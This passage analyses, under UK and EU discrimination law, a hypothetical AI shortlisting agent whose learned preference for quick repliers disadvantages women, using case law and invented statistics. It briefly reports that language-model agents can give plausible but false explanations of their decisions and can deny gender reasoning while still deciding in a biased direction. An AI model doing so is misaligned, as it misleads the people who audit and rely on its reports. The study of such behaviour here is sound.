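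Those who favour using indirect discrimination law, including Wachter and colleagues according to Parviainen, argue that it catches proxies better and makes claims easier to prove. A claimant needs to show only the rule's effect, not what the proxy is or why the model adopted it. *Allocating organs through algorithms and equitable access to transplantation* makes the same point about proxies for transplants, but warns that procedural difficulties make it harder for patients to detect violations and bring claims. Indirect discrimination law also leaves room to ask whether the feature is useful. Kelly-Lyth concedes that a trait such as slow speech might correlate with good sales, and that it is hard to tell merit from social preference when clients favour men.

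That last argument seems decisive for most learned correlations. Nearly every feature of a job application is more common in one group than another, and a ban without a defence would prohibit good criteria along with bad ones. But the argument does not cover cases where the model learned the feature because people had favoured a group. A claimant can plead both kinds of discrimination in the alternative, so she doesn't have to settle the academic dispute first.

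In the shortlisting agent's case, the recruiters' reactions may have been biased. If they rated men more highly than women, and men happened to reply sooner, the notes about quick repliers could reflect that bias. The company can check this by comparing the recruiters' ratings of men and women who replied equally fast. If the women's ratings are lower and nothing about the interviews explains it, the company may face a direct discrimination claim, even though the agent's rule mentions only reply time.

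### Predicting the group from the inputs

To find proxies, an auditor can measure how well the information given to the agent reveals the protected characteristic. Weerts and colleagues did this for sex, using records of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census. They used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one feature reduces uncertainty about another. It is 0 if the two are unrelated, and in these data it would be about 0.64 for a feature that revealed everyone's sex. A person's relationship to the head of the household scored only 0.271, because some of its categories were mixed. But two categories almost always revealed sex, as 19,715 of the 19,716 husbands were men and 2,328 of the 2,331 wives were women. An auditor therefore has to check each category as well as the overall score.

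By the same formula, reply speed scores only 0.02 in the third quarter, out of a maximum of 0.69. Someone who guessed that every quick replier was a man and every slow one a woman would be right 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

To find combinations of features that act as proxies, the auditor trains a model to guess each applicant's sex from all the inputs together. This model should preferably be of the same type as the one that makes the decisions, so that it can detect the same patterns. Even if it guesses well, the decision-making model may not use that information. A language model can usually tell an applicant's sex from names and CVs, so a high score is little evidence of how an agent built on one decides. Searching many combinations also turns up false links by chance. In the census data, all 23 people born in Laos were of Asian or Pacific origin, but that is a small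 sample, and the EU Court refused in *Jyske Finans* to infer ethnic origin from country of birth.

### Altering a feature and running the agent again

An auditor can test whether a decision rule uses a feature by changing one feature at a time, as in a matched-profile audit. This works well for a reply time or a single word such as "women's" on a CV, but badly for features the auditor cannot isolate, such as writing style. Nobody can rewrite an applicant's letter exactly as a man would have written it, and Weerts and colleagues point out that the attempt depends on contested assumptions about what makes a style male.

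Removing a feature has limited value as a test because the agent may use a related one instead. If the company deletes reply times, for example, the agent may rely on when applicants opened the message, and the gap between men and women will remain. Parviainen's (2026) doctoral dissertation, *AI and Algorithmic Recruitment Systems under EU Law*, notes that older recruitment systems looked for keywords, while those built on language models can reportedly infer a skill from a CV that never names it. The newer systems may be able to infer a missing proxy in the same way.

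The same dissertation explains why such systems need many more tests. A dozen CVs might be enough to expose a bias in an older system that added up points. A language model can respond very differently to a small change in wording, and can give different answers to identical input, so it may take hundreds of runs to detect a bias reliably. The number needed depends on the size of the effect. If replying late cut an application's chance of an invitation from 48% to 3%, a few dozen runs of each version would show it. If the drop were from 52% to 48%, the auditor would need about 2,400 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual significance level.

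Agents are also harder to test because they act in several steps and may learn as they go. According to Parviainen, the newest recruitment agents plan their own sequence of actions towards a goal, and some also adjust to experience. If an agent sends late repliers a reminder and reads their responses, changing only the recorded reply time misses part of the effect of replying late, so the auditor has to rerun the whole sequence. An agent that keeps notes may also record the test applicants and treat later real applicants differently, so the tests should run on a saved copy of the agent.

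### Reading the model, or asking the agent

Anyone can read the weight given to reply speed in a simple scoring formula, but Parviainen writes that even experts who have a language model's code and data cannot at present fully explain how it reaches its results. Some methods give partial explanations. For images, a saliency map marks the pixels to which a prediction is most sensitive, but Weerts and colleagues observe that it may highlight a face without revealing whether skin colour or something else about the face mattered. Researchers have also located a signal for expertise inside language models and changed hiring decisions by altering it. These methods require access to the model itself, which a company that buys the service from a supplier normally lacks. They would also miss the source of a preference that came from the agent's notes, since the model only acts on what it reads there.

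The company can ask the agent why it rejected the mother, but a language model can give a plausible explanation that is false, which Parviainen calls confabulation. The agent writes its explanation after the decision, so the explanation may not describe how the agent decided. Kelly-Lyth notes that people also rationalise their decisions afterwards. In experiments by Chataigner and colleagues, some agents rejected reasoning based on gender and still changed their answers in the biased direction.

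The answer is still useful as a lead. If the agent mentions family commitments, the auditor can add or remove signs of them and run the application again. If it mentions only promptness, that doesn't clear the agent. An existing note saying that an applicant "probably has children" is better evidence than either answer, because the agent may have read it before deciding.

### Working through the third quarter

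The company's log can also be used to divide the applicants into strata, groups of people who are alike in some respect, and compare men and women within each. In the third quarter the agent invited 48% of quick repliers and 3% of slow ones, and these rates were the same for men and women. These figures are also invented.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Replied within two hours | 600 | 400 |
| Of these, invited (48%) | 288 | 192 |
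| Replied later | 400 | 600 |
| Of these, invited (3%) | 12 | 18 |
| Total invited out of 1,000 | 300 (30%) | 210 (21%) |

The totals match the invitation rates for the quarter exactly. The gap is the difference in how many men and women reply quickly, multiplied by the advantage of doing so:

(0.60 − 0.40) × (0.48 − 0.03) = 0.20 × 0.45 = 0.09

The difference in reply times accounts for the whole nine-point gap. If as many women as men had replied within two hours, and the agent had kept inviting people at the same rates, it would have invited 30% of each.

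For the company this is useful evidence against direct discrimination, since an agent that marked down women for being women would probably have invited fewer of the women who replied quickly. But with 600 men and 400 women among the quick repliers, a real difference of about six percentage points in either direction could go undetected by chance. Equal averages can also conceal opposite effects, such as an agent that favours childless women and penalises mothers. The calculation also does not prove that the agent responds to reply speed itself, because quick repliers may differ in other ways that it detects. Rerunning the applications with changed reply times would show whether it does.

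### Why equal treatment within each group does not end the case

Even if men and women who replied at the same speed had the same chance, there may still be discrimination, although the company may argue otherwise. The Eastleigh pool let in men and women of pension age free and charged everyone else, so it treated the sexes alike within each stratum. The House of Lords still found direct discrimination, because pension age, which defined the strata, differed by sex.

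Reply speed does not match sex closely enough to make this direct discrimination, but the argument also fails for indirect discrimination. Section 19 applies to rules that treat everyone alike, and comparing only people with the same reply speed builds the disputed condition into the comparison. Conditional demographic disparity would have the same problem if it conditioned on reply speed. The table supports the mother's case because it shows which rule caused the disadvantage and how much of it that rule caused.

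Statisticians call this mistake included-variable bias, which means adjusting for a feature that has not been shown to be a fair basis for the decision. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) proposes looking for unjustified disparities between similarly qualified people, whether or not the decision-maker considered which group they belonged to. For the shortlisting agent, that would mean comparing men and women who would be equally good at answering customers. The company can't yet do this from its own records, because the agent invited 30 of the 1,000 people who replied late in the third quarter and the recruiters never met the other 970.

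## Naming the aim and showing that the rule serves it

Once the mother has shown that the two-hour preference disadvantages women and disadvantaged her, the company has to justify the preference, provided it is not direct discrimination. The company must name an aim and produce evidence that inviting quick repliers serves that aim. Since none of its staff chose the preference, the company first has to work out what purpose, if any, it served.

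### Aim, learned target and rule

Suppose the company tells the tribunal that it wants customer-support staff who do the job well, which includes answering customers promptly, and who stay. The agent had no information about how well people worked or how long they stayed. It learned from the recruiters' ratings of the people they interviewed, so what it learned to predict, which computer scientists call its target, was the recruiters' approval. From those ratings it developed the rule of preferring people who answered within two hours.

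Only the company's aim counts, because section 19 requires the organisation that applies a rule to justify it. The recruiters may have liked applicants who were fun to talk to, and the supplier may have wanted a product that recruiters would recommend, but neither wish justifies turning the mother down. The company also can't offer the agent's target of pleasing the recruiters as its aim, because pleasing them matters to the business only if the people they like are good at the job.

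The company can try to prove the connection in steps, by showing that reply speed predicts the recruiters' ratings and that the ratings predict good work. But the link between reply speed and good work can be much weaker than either step. Suppose each correlation is 0.3, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If reply speed is related to good work only through the ratings, its correlation with good work is 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. Direct evidence that quick repliers work better or stay longer would be much more convincing, and the company could then leave the ratings out of its defence.

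The target a system predicts can differ greatly from its aim. *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (Weerts, 2026), a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the Dutch equality body, describes a widely used commercial algorithm in American health care for deciding which patients should get extra care. It predicted the cost of each patient's care as a stand-in for the patient's needs. Patients of colour received lower scores than equally ill white patients because they were on average less well insured, so less was spent on their care. Instead predicting whether patients had chronic conditions produced less skewed scores.

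Targets based on human judgement can carry the prejudices of the people judging. When the Dutch student finance agency checked whether students lived away from their parents, its staff picked students with a non-European migration background for home visits six times as often as other students. An algorithm trained on such choices would tend to repeat them. Weerts adds that nobody can tell from a dataset alone whether its target measures what it should, because that depends on how people produced the data. Her report does not cover generative AI, but the same problem arises when a language model takes notes on what recruiters liked.

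### *Seldon* and aims named afterwards

The company will name its aim only after it finds out about the preference. The UK Supreme Court considered whether the law allows this in *Seldon v Clarkson Wright and Jakes (A Partnership)* (2012). Mr Seldon was a partner in a law firm whose partnership deed required partners to retire at the end of the year they turned 65. He wanted to work for about three more years, the other partners refused, and he claimed age discrimination.

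The firm put six aims to the employment tribunal, which accepted that three were genuine: keeping younger lawyers by giving them a chance of partnership, planning for vacancies, and limiting the need to expel partners for poor performance. The tribunal was not persuaded that the firm had the others, which included encouraging partners to save for retirement.

The Supreme Court held that it did not matter that nobody had minuted the reasons for the retirement clause. Lady Hale wrote that the aim "has to be the actual objective" but "may be an ex post facto rationalisation", so an organisation may put its aim into words later. Lord Hope added that it made no difference if the partners "did not apply their minds to the issue at all", because the tribunal decides whether a rule is justified. The case concerned direct age discrimination, but the lower courts had taken the principle that an aim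 can be stated later from cases on indirect discrimination, so that principle should help the company too.

The company's position is still weaker than the law firm's, because the partners had at least agreed to the retirement clause. Lady Hale relied on *Petersen* (2010), in which the EU Court told a German court to look for the reason for "maintaining the measure". The company will have such a reason once it discovers the two-hour preference and decides to keep it. But Lord Hope held that a tribunal must assess the justification as of the time when the organisation applied the rule to the claimant, and when the agent rejected the mother, nobody was maintaining the preference because nobody knew about it.

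The company's best answer is still that it pursued its aim through the agent as a whole. A tribunal could accept this under *Seldon*, but it would look for signs that the company had the aim at the time. Targets for staff turnover or a job advert that stressed prompt service would help. A company that had never counted how many staff left would find it hard to argue that its aim was to retain staff. The Employment Appeal Tribunal said in *Seldon* that tribunals may "look with particular care" at aims that the rule-maker may not have had in mind.

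The company also cannot make some of the arguments that would support a written rule. The appeal tribunal treated the predictability and consistency of a general rule as an important part of its justification, but applicants cannot plan around a preference that no one has told them about. Lady Hale gave some weight to the partners' recent renegotiation of their deed, which suggested that they thought the clause was fair, whereas nobody negotiated the agent's preference.

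### Why "accuracy" and "efficiency" are too vague

Direct age discrimination can be justified only by aims of social policy, such as sharing jobs between generations. Indirect discrimination can be justified by a wider range of aims, and a real business need can be enough, as the UK Supreme Court confirmed in *Homer*. Wanting capable staff who stay should therefore be a legitimate aim in principle.

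The aim must also suit the particular business. Lady Hale gave the example of an employer that says it wants to recruit young people to balance its workforce, although it has no trouble recruiting them and is losing its experienced staff. By the same reasoning, a company whose support staff rarely leave could not rely on the need to keep them as its aim.

A company defending an AI system may prefer to say that its aim was accurate or efficient recruitment, but efficiency is too vague because it would justify almost any way of getting through applications, including discarding half of them unread. Lady Hale made a similar point about the law firm's aims of keeping staff and planning ahead, which she said might, taken to extremes, justify almost any retirement age. She also found it hard to see flexibility for employers as an aim in itself rather than a means to something else.

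Accuracy means that a prediction matches what later happened, so the company has to say what the agent was predicting. An agent could predict very accurately which applicants the recruiters would like but very poorly which would stay. Reducing the share of new support staff who leave within a year, for example, is a better aim because evidence could show that the rule fails to serve it.

### Pursuing the aim consistently

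Whether a rule is justified can depend on which aim it is meant to serve. *Petersen* concerned a German law that barred dentists over 68 from treating patients under the public insurance scheme but let them go on treating private patients. According to Lady Hale's summary in *Seldon*, the EU Court accepted that protecting patients' health was a legitimate aim but found the exception for private practice inconsistent with it, though not with the aim of controlling public spending on health. A third possible aim, sharing out work between older and younger dentists, could justify the limit if the scheme had too many dentists or was at risk of having too many.

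A tribunal can apply this by looking at what the company does elsewhere. If the company takes on agency staff or transfers its own employees into customer support without considering how fast they answer messages, it can hardly say that reply speed is important for the job. The same is true if it lets support staff leave customers' emails until the next day. But the 30 slow repliers whom the agent invited in the third quarter do not show inconsistency, because employers often let other strengths outweigh a weakness.

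The EU Court has also rejected rules that affect people whom the aim does not concern. In *Kücükdeveci* (2010), a German law ignored years worked before the age of 25 when calculating notice periods. It was meant to make it easier for employers to recruit young people, who could supposedly cope better with losing a job. But the law shortened the notice of everyone who had started young, however old they were at dismissal, so the Court held that it was not appropriate. The two-hour preference has a similar fault if the agent applies it to people seeking daytime shifts, whose evening availability is irrelevant.

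*Petersen* and *Kücükdeveci* were about direct age discrimination, for which the law permits a narrower range of aims than for indirect discrimination. But an Advocate General whom Lady Hale quotes considered the requirements of the proportionality test "essentially the same" for both.

### Evidence for the rule as it stands

A consistent rule must also serve its aim. In *Seldon* the appeal tribunal found no evidence that lawyers' performance drops off at around 65, so the firm had not shown that retirement at that age was a suitable way of avoiding disputes about performance. Lady Hale distinguished between "justifying a retirement age and justifying this retirement age", and let the employment tribunal examine the choice of 65 against the firm's other aims too.

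The company may be able to show that people who never answer messages make poor recruits, but that would not justify favouring a reply at nine o'clock over one at ten. It needs evidence that people who reply within two hours make better recruits than people who reply later, and nobody considered whether two hours was the right cutoff for the agent's rule.

Some scholars think that AI systems will usually have such evidence, which the Greek police lacked for their 1.70 m height requirement. *Discriminatory algorithms. A proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim?* (Martínez-Ramil, 2022) reviews the EU Court's case law and examines a recruitment tool that discriminated through proxies. It agrees with earlier writers that, in most scenarios, an AI system's discriminatory outputs would meet the requirements for both indirect discrimination and its justification. They reason that an employer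 wants good staff, and machine learning finds the features that best predict who will be good. Any feature the system relies on therefore helps to achieve the aim, and dropping it makes the predictions worse.

Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*, accept that a court might treat a system's accuracy on data kept aside for testing as a justification. They discuss a recruitment tool that Amazon developed but, by its own account, never used. The company had hired mostly men, and the tool learned from those decisions to mark down CVs that mentioned, for example, a women's chess team. Accuracy would be a poor defence if the past decisions did not reflect how good the employees were, because the tool would then be accurately predicting biased decisions.

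A system that is accurate in testing may be less accurate in use, for instance when an employer uses it in circumstances unlike those it learned from. The world can also change after the test, which computer scientists call concept drift. Applicants who cannot see how the employer collected its data and built its system will struggle to prove either problem.

These objections are especially strong against the shortlisting agent. Its preference formed after the supplier had tested the model, so the supplier's accuracy figures do not cover it. It learned only from recruiters' opinions of the people it had already selected. Martínez-Ramil's view is more convincing where a system learns from the result the organisation cares about and that result is recorded for everyone affected. An insurer that knows every customer's claims comes close to this, unlike an employer that never hears again from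 the people it rejects.

A rule that is accurate on average can also work for one group and fail for another. Weerts notes that long-term smoking is a more important predictor of heart disease in women than in men, so leaving it out of a model may make the model worse for women. Reply speed could have a similar problem. A slow answer may suggest little interest in the job among people with free evenings, but parents of small children may simply have been putting them to bed.

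Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues also draw on an Advocate General's opinion in *YS v NK*, a case about cuts to large pensions, most of which went to men. She thought the test for justifying the cuts could be less strict because they did not worsen the existing economic inequality between the sexes. A rule that leads to fewer job interviews for mothers does worsen it, so a tribunal that followed her reasoning would expect stronger evidence from the company.

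### The Dutch decision on Meta's job adverts

In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided a case about the algorithm Facebook uses to choose who sees job adverts, which had learned from people's behaviour. Global Witness, a campaign organisation, had placed real job adverts on Facebook in several countries in 2022 and 2023 and let the algorithm choose their audience. According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, 90.9% of the adverts for typically male jobs, such as mechanic, went to men, and 78.6% of those for typically female jobs, such as preschool teacher, went to women.

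The algorithm learns from what users click on. Its target was clicks, much as the shortlisting agent's target was the recruiters' approval, and the resulting rule distributed the adverts unequally. Meta, which owns Facebook, did not let advertisers target job adverts by gender.

The Institute held that the research raised a presumption of indirect sex discrimination and that Meta had not rebutted it. *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*, by the claimants' lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira, explains the reasoning. The Institute held that the algorithm could promote stereotyping if it was not monitored, so Meta had a duty of care to investigate how far this was happening and to neutralise it. Meta had not shown that it had done so. Dotto's *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights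 body rules* quotes the Institute's further finding that Meta acknowledged that gender data could be part of the algorithm and did not refute that this could promote stereotyping.

On these accounts, Meta lost despite its algorithm's accuracy in predicting clicks, because it could not show that it had checked what the algorithm had learned. This is hard to reconcile with the view that good prediction will usually be enough. If a British tribunal reasoned in the same way, the company's ignorance of the two-hour preference would count against it.

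Dotto reports that the decision is not legally binding and that a British tribunal could ignore it, although a Dutch court would have to consider it if the case went further. France's equality body has since reached a similar conclusion about Facebook's job adverts, but Meta rejects it, according to Digital Watch's *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads*.

In its *Samenvatting Onderzoek kwantitatieve methoden om algoritmische discriminatie te meten en te voorkomen* (2026), a summary of Weerts's research, the Institute (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) advises organisations to ask whether each variable that disadvantages a group is suitable for the stated aim. Showing that the system as a whole is useful is therefore not enough. Where a small dataset leaves statistical doubt about whether a variable disadvantages a group, the Institute recommends leaving the variable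 out, citing the Dutch driving maxim "when in doubt, don't overtake". Leaving it out seems at least as sensible where the disadvantage is clear but the variable's usefulness is in doubt.

### What the company's own records can prove

In the third quarter the agent invited 510 people, 480 who had replied within two hours and 30 who had replied later. Suppose the recruiters hired a fifth of each group and the company checked a year later which of those hired still worked there. These figures are invented too.

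| | Invited | Hired | Stayed a year | Share who stayed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick repliers | 480 | 96 | 69 | 72% | 62% to 80% |
| Slow repliers | 30 | 6 | 4 | 67% | 30% to 90% |

The company could say that quick repliers are five percentage points more likely to stay. But the last column gives the range of true rates that fit the data reasonably well, and for the slow repliers it is enormous. It comes from a formula that works for small samples, where p is the share who stayed, n is the number hired and z is 1.96:

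[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 4/6 and n = 6, this gives 0.60 ± 0.30. If one more of the slow repliers had stayed, their rate would have been 83%, well above that of the quick repliers. A similar calculation for the gap between the groups shows that quick repliers could be anywhere from about 20 percentage points less likely to stay to about 43 points more likely. The company cannot tell from these records whether reply speed predicts staying.

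Reply speed could still produce an accuracy figure that sounds respectable. Predicting that every quick replier would stay and every slow one would leave would be right for 71 of the 102 recruits, or 70%. But predicting that everybody would stay would be right for 73, so using reply speed makes the predictions slightly worse on these records.

Collecting more records of the same kind would not solve the problem. At six slow repliers a quarter, the company would need nearly four years to hire 90 of them. These hires would also be untypical, since the agent invites only 3% of slow repliers, presumably those with unusually strong applications. Because of selective feedback, the company would still know nothing about the rest.

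### A trial that could settle it

The company could find out by temporarily changing how it recruits. It would give the agent the same reply time for every applicant and remove the notes about quick replies, so that the agent had to choose on other grounds. It would record the real reply times separately, keep them from the recruiters, and follow everyone it hired for a year. It would also have to check that the agent had not switched to a substitute for reply speed.

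Half the applicants reply late. If they are otherwise as good as the rest, about 255 of the 510 people invited each quarter would be slow repliers, and the recruiters would hire about 51 from each group. The number of recruits the company needs in each group depends on how big a difference it wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual significance level, the number is roughly:

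n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

If 72% of quick repliers and 52% of slow ones stay, the trial needs about 90 recruits in each group, which the company would have after two quarters. If the slow repliers' true rate is 62%, the trial needs about 340 in each group, which would take nearly seven quarters. The trial would also show whether the rate changes at two hours, or whether people who reply after five hours are just as likely to stay.

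Organisations often resist such trials. Weerts interviewed 14 data professionals in the Dutch public and semi-public sector, who said that selecting people at random is sometimes undesirable or impractical. It would be unethical, for example, to lend money to someone who almost certainly can't repay it. Inspectors may also feel they are wasting time on people who have almost certainly done nothing wrong. These objections are weak here because the company would only interview applicants it has no proven reason to reject.

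The delay is a more serious difficulty, because the company must wait a year to learn who stayed. It can test the other part of its aim much sooner by measuring how quickly new recruits answer customers in their first weeks. If the slow repliers answer customers as promptly as everyone else, the company will lose its most natural argument for the preference before the year is over.

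## Looking for a less discriminatory way, and weighing what remains

If the trial shows that recruits who replied within two hours do stay longer, the two-hour preference serves the company's aim. It must still be necessary, and the remaining harm to women must be in proportion to what it achieves.

### *Homer* and the meaning of "reasonably necessary"

Mr Homer retired from the police in 1995, aged 51, and became a legal adviser at the Police National Legal Database, which advises police forces. He had no law degree, but his employer accepted his experience and police exams instead. In 2005 it introduced a pay structure meant to attract and keep staff. The structure had three steps above the starting grade, and the highest step required a law degree. Mr Homer met every other condition for it. When his employer turned him down, he was 62 and expected to retire at 65, and a part-time degree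 would have taken him at least four years.

An employment tribunal found that this was indirect age discrimination and that the employer had not justified it. But the tribunal treated "appropriate", "necessary" and "proportionate" as interchangeable, and the UK Supreme Court held in 2012 that they are not. Lady Hale wrote that a measure must be "both an appropriate means of achieving the legitimate aim and (reasonably) necessary". Pay scales that rise with age, whatever a person's experience, are not an appropriate way to reward experience. A measure that suits its aim but goes further than the employer reasonably needs fails on necessity.

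Lady Hale also divided the employer's aim into recruiting new staff, keeping recent recruits and keeping long-serving staff, since a degree requirement might help with one but not another. The company's aim also has two parts, because it wants staff who answer customers promptly and who stay. A short exercise in answering customers would test promptness but give little indication of who will leave within a year, so the company could fairly object that this alternative serves only one part of its aim.

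Whether the employer could justify its rule in Mr Homer's case depended partly on the alternatives, such as a clause protecting staff who had joined under the old rules. The Supreme Court sent the case back, and the employment tribunal decided that the employer had not justified its actions, according to the HR information service Brightmine. A personal exception for Mr Homer would not have answered his claim, because an exception has to cover everyone the rule disadvantages. The company therefore can't defend the two-hour preference by offering the mother a late interview while its agent keeps rejecting other people who reply at ten o'clock.

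### Who decides what is necessary

Like the shortlisting agent, Lisa Lax, the employee in the Court of Appeal case *Hardys & Hansons Plc v Lax* (2005), drew up shortlists, in her case of prospective tenants for a pub company. When she came back from maternity leave in 2002, she asked to work part-time or share the job, and the company refused. One of its witnesses told the employment tribunal that two people could share the work only if they were telepathic. The tribunal found that the company's witnesses had greatly exaggerated the difficulties and had not explored what she meant by working flexibly. It accepted a slight risk that job-sharers would shortlist an unsuitable tenant. But other managers interviewed everyone on the shortlist before choosing, so they would have noticed the mistake.

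In *Hardys and Hansons Plc v Lax*, the employer argued on appeal that the tribunal should have asked only whether the employer's decision fell within the range of views a reasonable employer might hold. Lord Justice Pill rejected this, holding that the tribunal must make its own judgment, based on a fair and detailed look at how the business works. But he also held that "necessary" is qualified by "reasonably", and that employers do "not have to demonstrate that no other proposal is possible".

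The company with the shortlisting agent therefore does not have to test every agent it could have built. But it cannot justify the two-hour preference by arguing that a sensible employer might have thought it useful, particularly as nobody there had thought about it. Its recruiters interview everyone the agent invites, so they would catch most of the mistakes that a slightly less selective shortlist let through, as the pub company's managers would have done.

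### How far cost counts

Companies often object to an alternative because it costs more. The leading case on that argument is *Heskett v Secretary of State for Justice* (2020). Craig Heskett was a probation officer in a pay band with 25 points. When he joined the band, he could expect to move up three points a year and reach the top in eight or nine years. After the government limited public-sector pay rises in 2010, his employer cut the rate to one point a year, so reaching the top would take 23 years. Younger officers lost most, because more of their older colleagues were already at or near the top.

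The Court of Appeal held that the employer could justify the slower climb. Littleton Chambers, a set of barristers, explains that the defence fails if the employer's aim is "no more than a wish to save costs". An employer that has to live within its means may still have a legitimate aim, and a tribunal should describe the aim fairly as a whole. Lord Justice Underhill saw no principled reason to ignore an employer's real financial constraints. He also accepted that an employer can sometimes justify an urgent measure in the short term even if it could not justify keeping it.

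So the company loses if its only argument is that the agent is cheaper than a fairer way of choosing. It has a stronger case if it can produce a recruitment budget and say what the fairer way would force it to give up. *Heskett* might also cover the weeks the company needs to replace the preference after discovering it, but is unlikely to cover the months before, when the company was not responding to any problem. The company's figures must also withstand scrutiny. In *Allonby*, an earlier case about a college that dismissed part-time teachers, the Court of Appeal criticised a tribunal for not asking whether milder measures would have saved the same £13,000 a year.

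### Equally accurate models with different gaps

Computer scientists have shown that there is often a fairer system that predicts no worse, so a company that accepts all this may still be wrong to claim that it has no alternative. Imagine a lender with 100 male and 100 female applicants, where half of each group would repay. One model's only mistakes are approving 20 men who would not repay and refusing 20 women who would. Another wrongly approves ten men and ten women, and wrongly refuses ten men and ten women. Both are wrong about 40 of the 200 applicants, so both are 80% accurate, but the first approves 70 men and 30 women and the second approves 50 of each.

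Different models can perform the same task about equally well, which researchers call model multiplicity. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) treats two models as equally good if the difference in their performance on test data is too small to matter in the context. Developers already build many versions of a model in search of the most accurate one, trying different input features, ways of filling in missing data and technical settings. The paper suggests that they compare the disparities of those versions at the same time, and choose the least discriminatory of those that perform about equally well. It cites Upstart, an American company that uses machine learning to assess loans, where an independent monitor found models with smaller disparities and comparable performance without searching every stage of development.

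They claim only that a *less* discriminatory model almost certainly exists, and give three reasons why the improvement may be small. A very accurate model has few mistakes to redistribute. Nobody knows in advance which change will help most. And the search costs money, sometimes more than a developer can afford. The first reason may become more important. Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026), in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, argue that removing barriers in the civil rights era often made selection both fairer and more accurate, whereas AI that learns more about people may predict better by picking up existing inequalities. If groups really differ in the outcome the model predicts, no choice among accurate models will remove the whole gap.

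*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) describes a mathematical version of this search by Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, which looks for the scoring formula with the smallest disparity on a fixed set of data. They limit both kinds of error, accepting people who turn out badly and rejecting people who would have done well, so that the new formula cannot reduce the disparity by making many more mistakes of either kind. Their technique, mixed-integer programming, can look for the best formula of a given type, but they apply it to linear formulas, which add up weighted features and are nothing like an agent built on a language model.

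Laufer and colleagues found a flaw in any definition of a less discriminatory alternative that rests only on measured results. A rule could pick exactly those past applicants who turned out well, then invite the same share of men as of women from among the new ones. It would be perfectly accurate on the old data and have no disparity on the new data, but it would be useless because it can't predict who will do well. No reasonable court would accept it, yet there is no sharp line between this rule and a model that has fitted its data too closely.

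Developers normally check how a model will perform on new cases by testing it on data they have held back. In a lawsuit no such data are left, because both sides have already seen the records. Laufer and colleagues conclude that a court must estimate how well a proposed alternative would perform on future applicants, and judge whether it is reasonable, partly by comparing its complexity with the original model's. Simpler models tend to perform better on new cases.

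Laufer and colleagues also examined how hard it is to find a less discriminatory model. The size of each group and its rate of good outcomes limit which combinations of accuracy and disparity are possible, but in most realistic settings a model with less disparity exists. Finding one is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case, but they argue that this seldom matters in practice. When they generated alternative models at random, some had smaller disparities on new data, sometimes with no loss of performance. A company can't justify not looking by claiming that a perfect search is impossible, and *Lax* does not require a perfect search.

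Searching through many versions of an agent can turn up one that looks fairer only by chance, a problem Black and others have called D-hacking. Suppose a developer builds ten versions, all with a true gap of nine percentage points between men's and women's invitation rates, and tests each on a different 1,000 men and 1,000 women. By chance, the best of the ten will show a gap of about six points. If the developer reports that version as the fairer alternative, the improvement will disappear when the company uses it. The developer should test the chosen version again on fresh applicants, and a claimant's expert who tries hundreds of versions should do the same.

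### Changing an agent instead of a model

Laufer and colleagues deliberately assume that the training data and the prediction target are fixed. Neither is fixed for the shortlisting agent, which learned its preference from notes. That gives the company many more ways to reduce the disadvantage, most of them cheaper than training a model:

- It can change the instructions, by telling the agent to disregard reply times. This is the quickest option and the least reliable, since models told to disregard gender on Japanese CVs went on favouring women.
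- It can edit the memory, by deleting the notes about quick repliers. The agent will probably write similar notes again unless the company also changes what it may record or the feedback it gets from the recruiters.
- It can change the tools, for example by giving the agent a work-sample test to send out, or a messaging tool that writes to applicants at midday and allows them until the next evening.
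- It can withhold information, so that the agent never sees when an applicant replied or anything it could use as a substitute.
- It can do without the agent. At five minutes each, 2,000 applications would take recruiters 167 hours a quarter, about one person's working month. Human recruiters have biases too, so the company would have to measure the gap again.

Three wordings of the instructions, three memory settings, two sets of tools and four lists of withheld information make 72 versions of the agent, and each needs repeated runs. The company can easily test some of these choices on saved applications. If it hides reply times, for instance, it can rerun the spring round and see whom the agent would have invited. But it has to test a midday message on real applicants, because nobody knows how quickly the same people would have answered at noon.

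The result of a single test also may not last. An agent that treats men and women alike on the day the company clears the agent's notes may develop a new preference after three rounds of feedback. The fair comparison is between versions that have each run long enough to accumulate notes.

A tribunal could reasonably expect an employer with 2,000 applicants to try the obvious alternatives, but no tribunal will expect it to work through 72 versions. The most obvious alternative is to stop showing the agent the information that caused the gap.

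### Three ways of inviting 510 people

Suppose the company compares three options, testing each on a different 1,000 men and 1,000 women and inviting 510 people to interview under each. The first keeps the current agent. The second hides reply times and their substitutes from the agent. In the third, every applicant takes a short work-sample test, answering invented customers' questions, and the agent chooses by the results. The interviewers then say which of the people they met they would be willing to appoint. The figures are invented.

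| Option | Men invited | Women invited | Ratio of women's rate to men's | Rated appointable | Extra cost per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current agent | 300 | 210 | 0.70 | 62% | none |
| Agent without reply times | 264 | 246 | 0.93 | 61% | none |
| Work-sample test | 259 | 251 | 0.97 | 64% | £18,000 |

The company will point out that the current agent finds more appointable people than the agent without reply times, 62% against 61%. That is about 316 people against 311. But with 510 interviews for each option, the standard error of the difference is

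√[(0.62 × 0.38)/510 + (0.61 × 0.39)/510] = 0.030

or three percentage points. A one-point difference is well inside what chance would produce if the two options were equally good. The true difference could be anything from about seven points in the current agent's favour to five points against it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of one point, the company would need about 37,000 interviews for each option, which would take more than 18 years at 510 a quarter.

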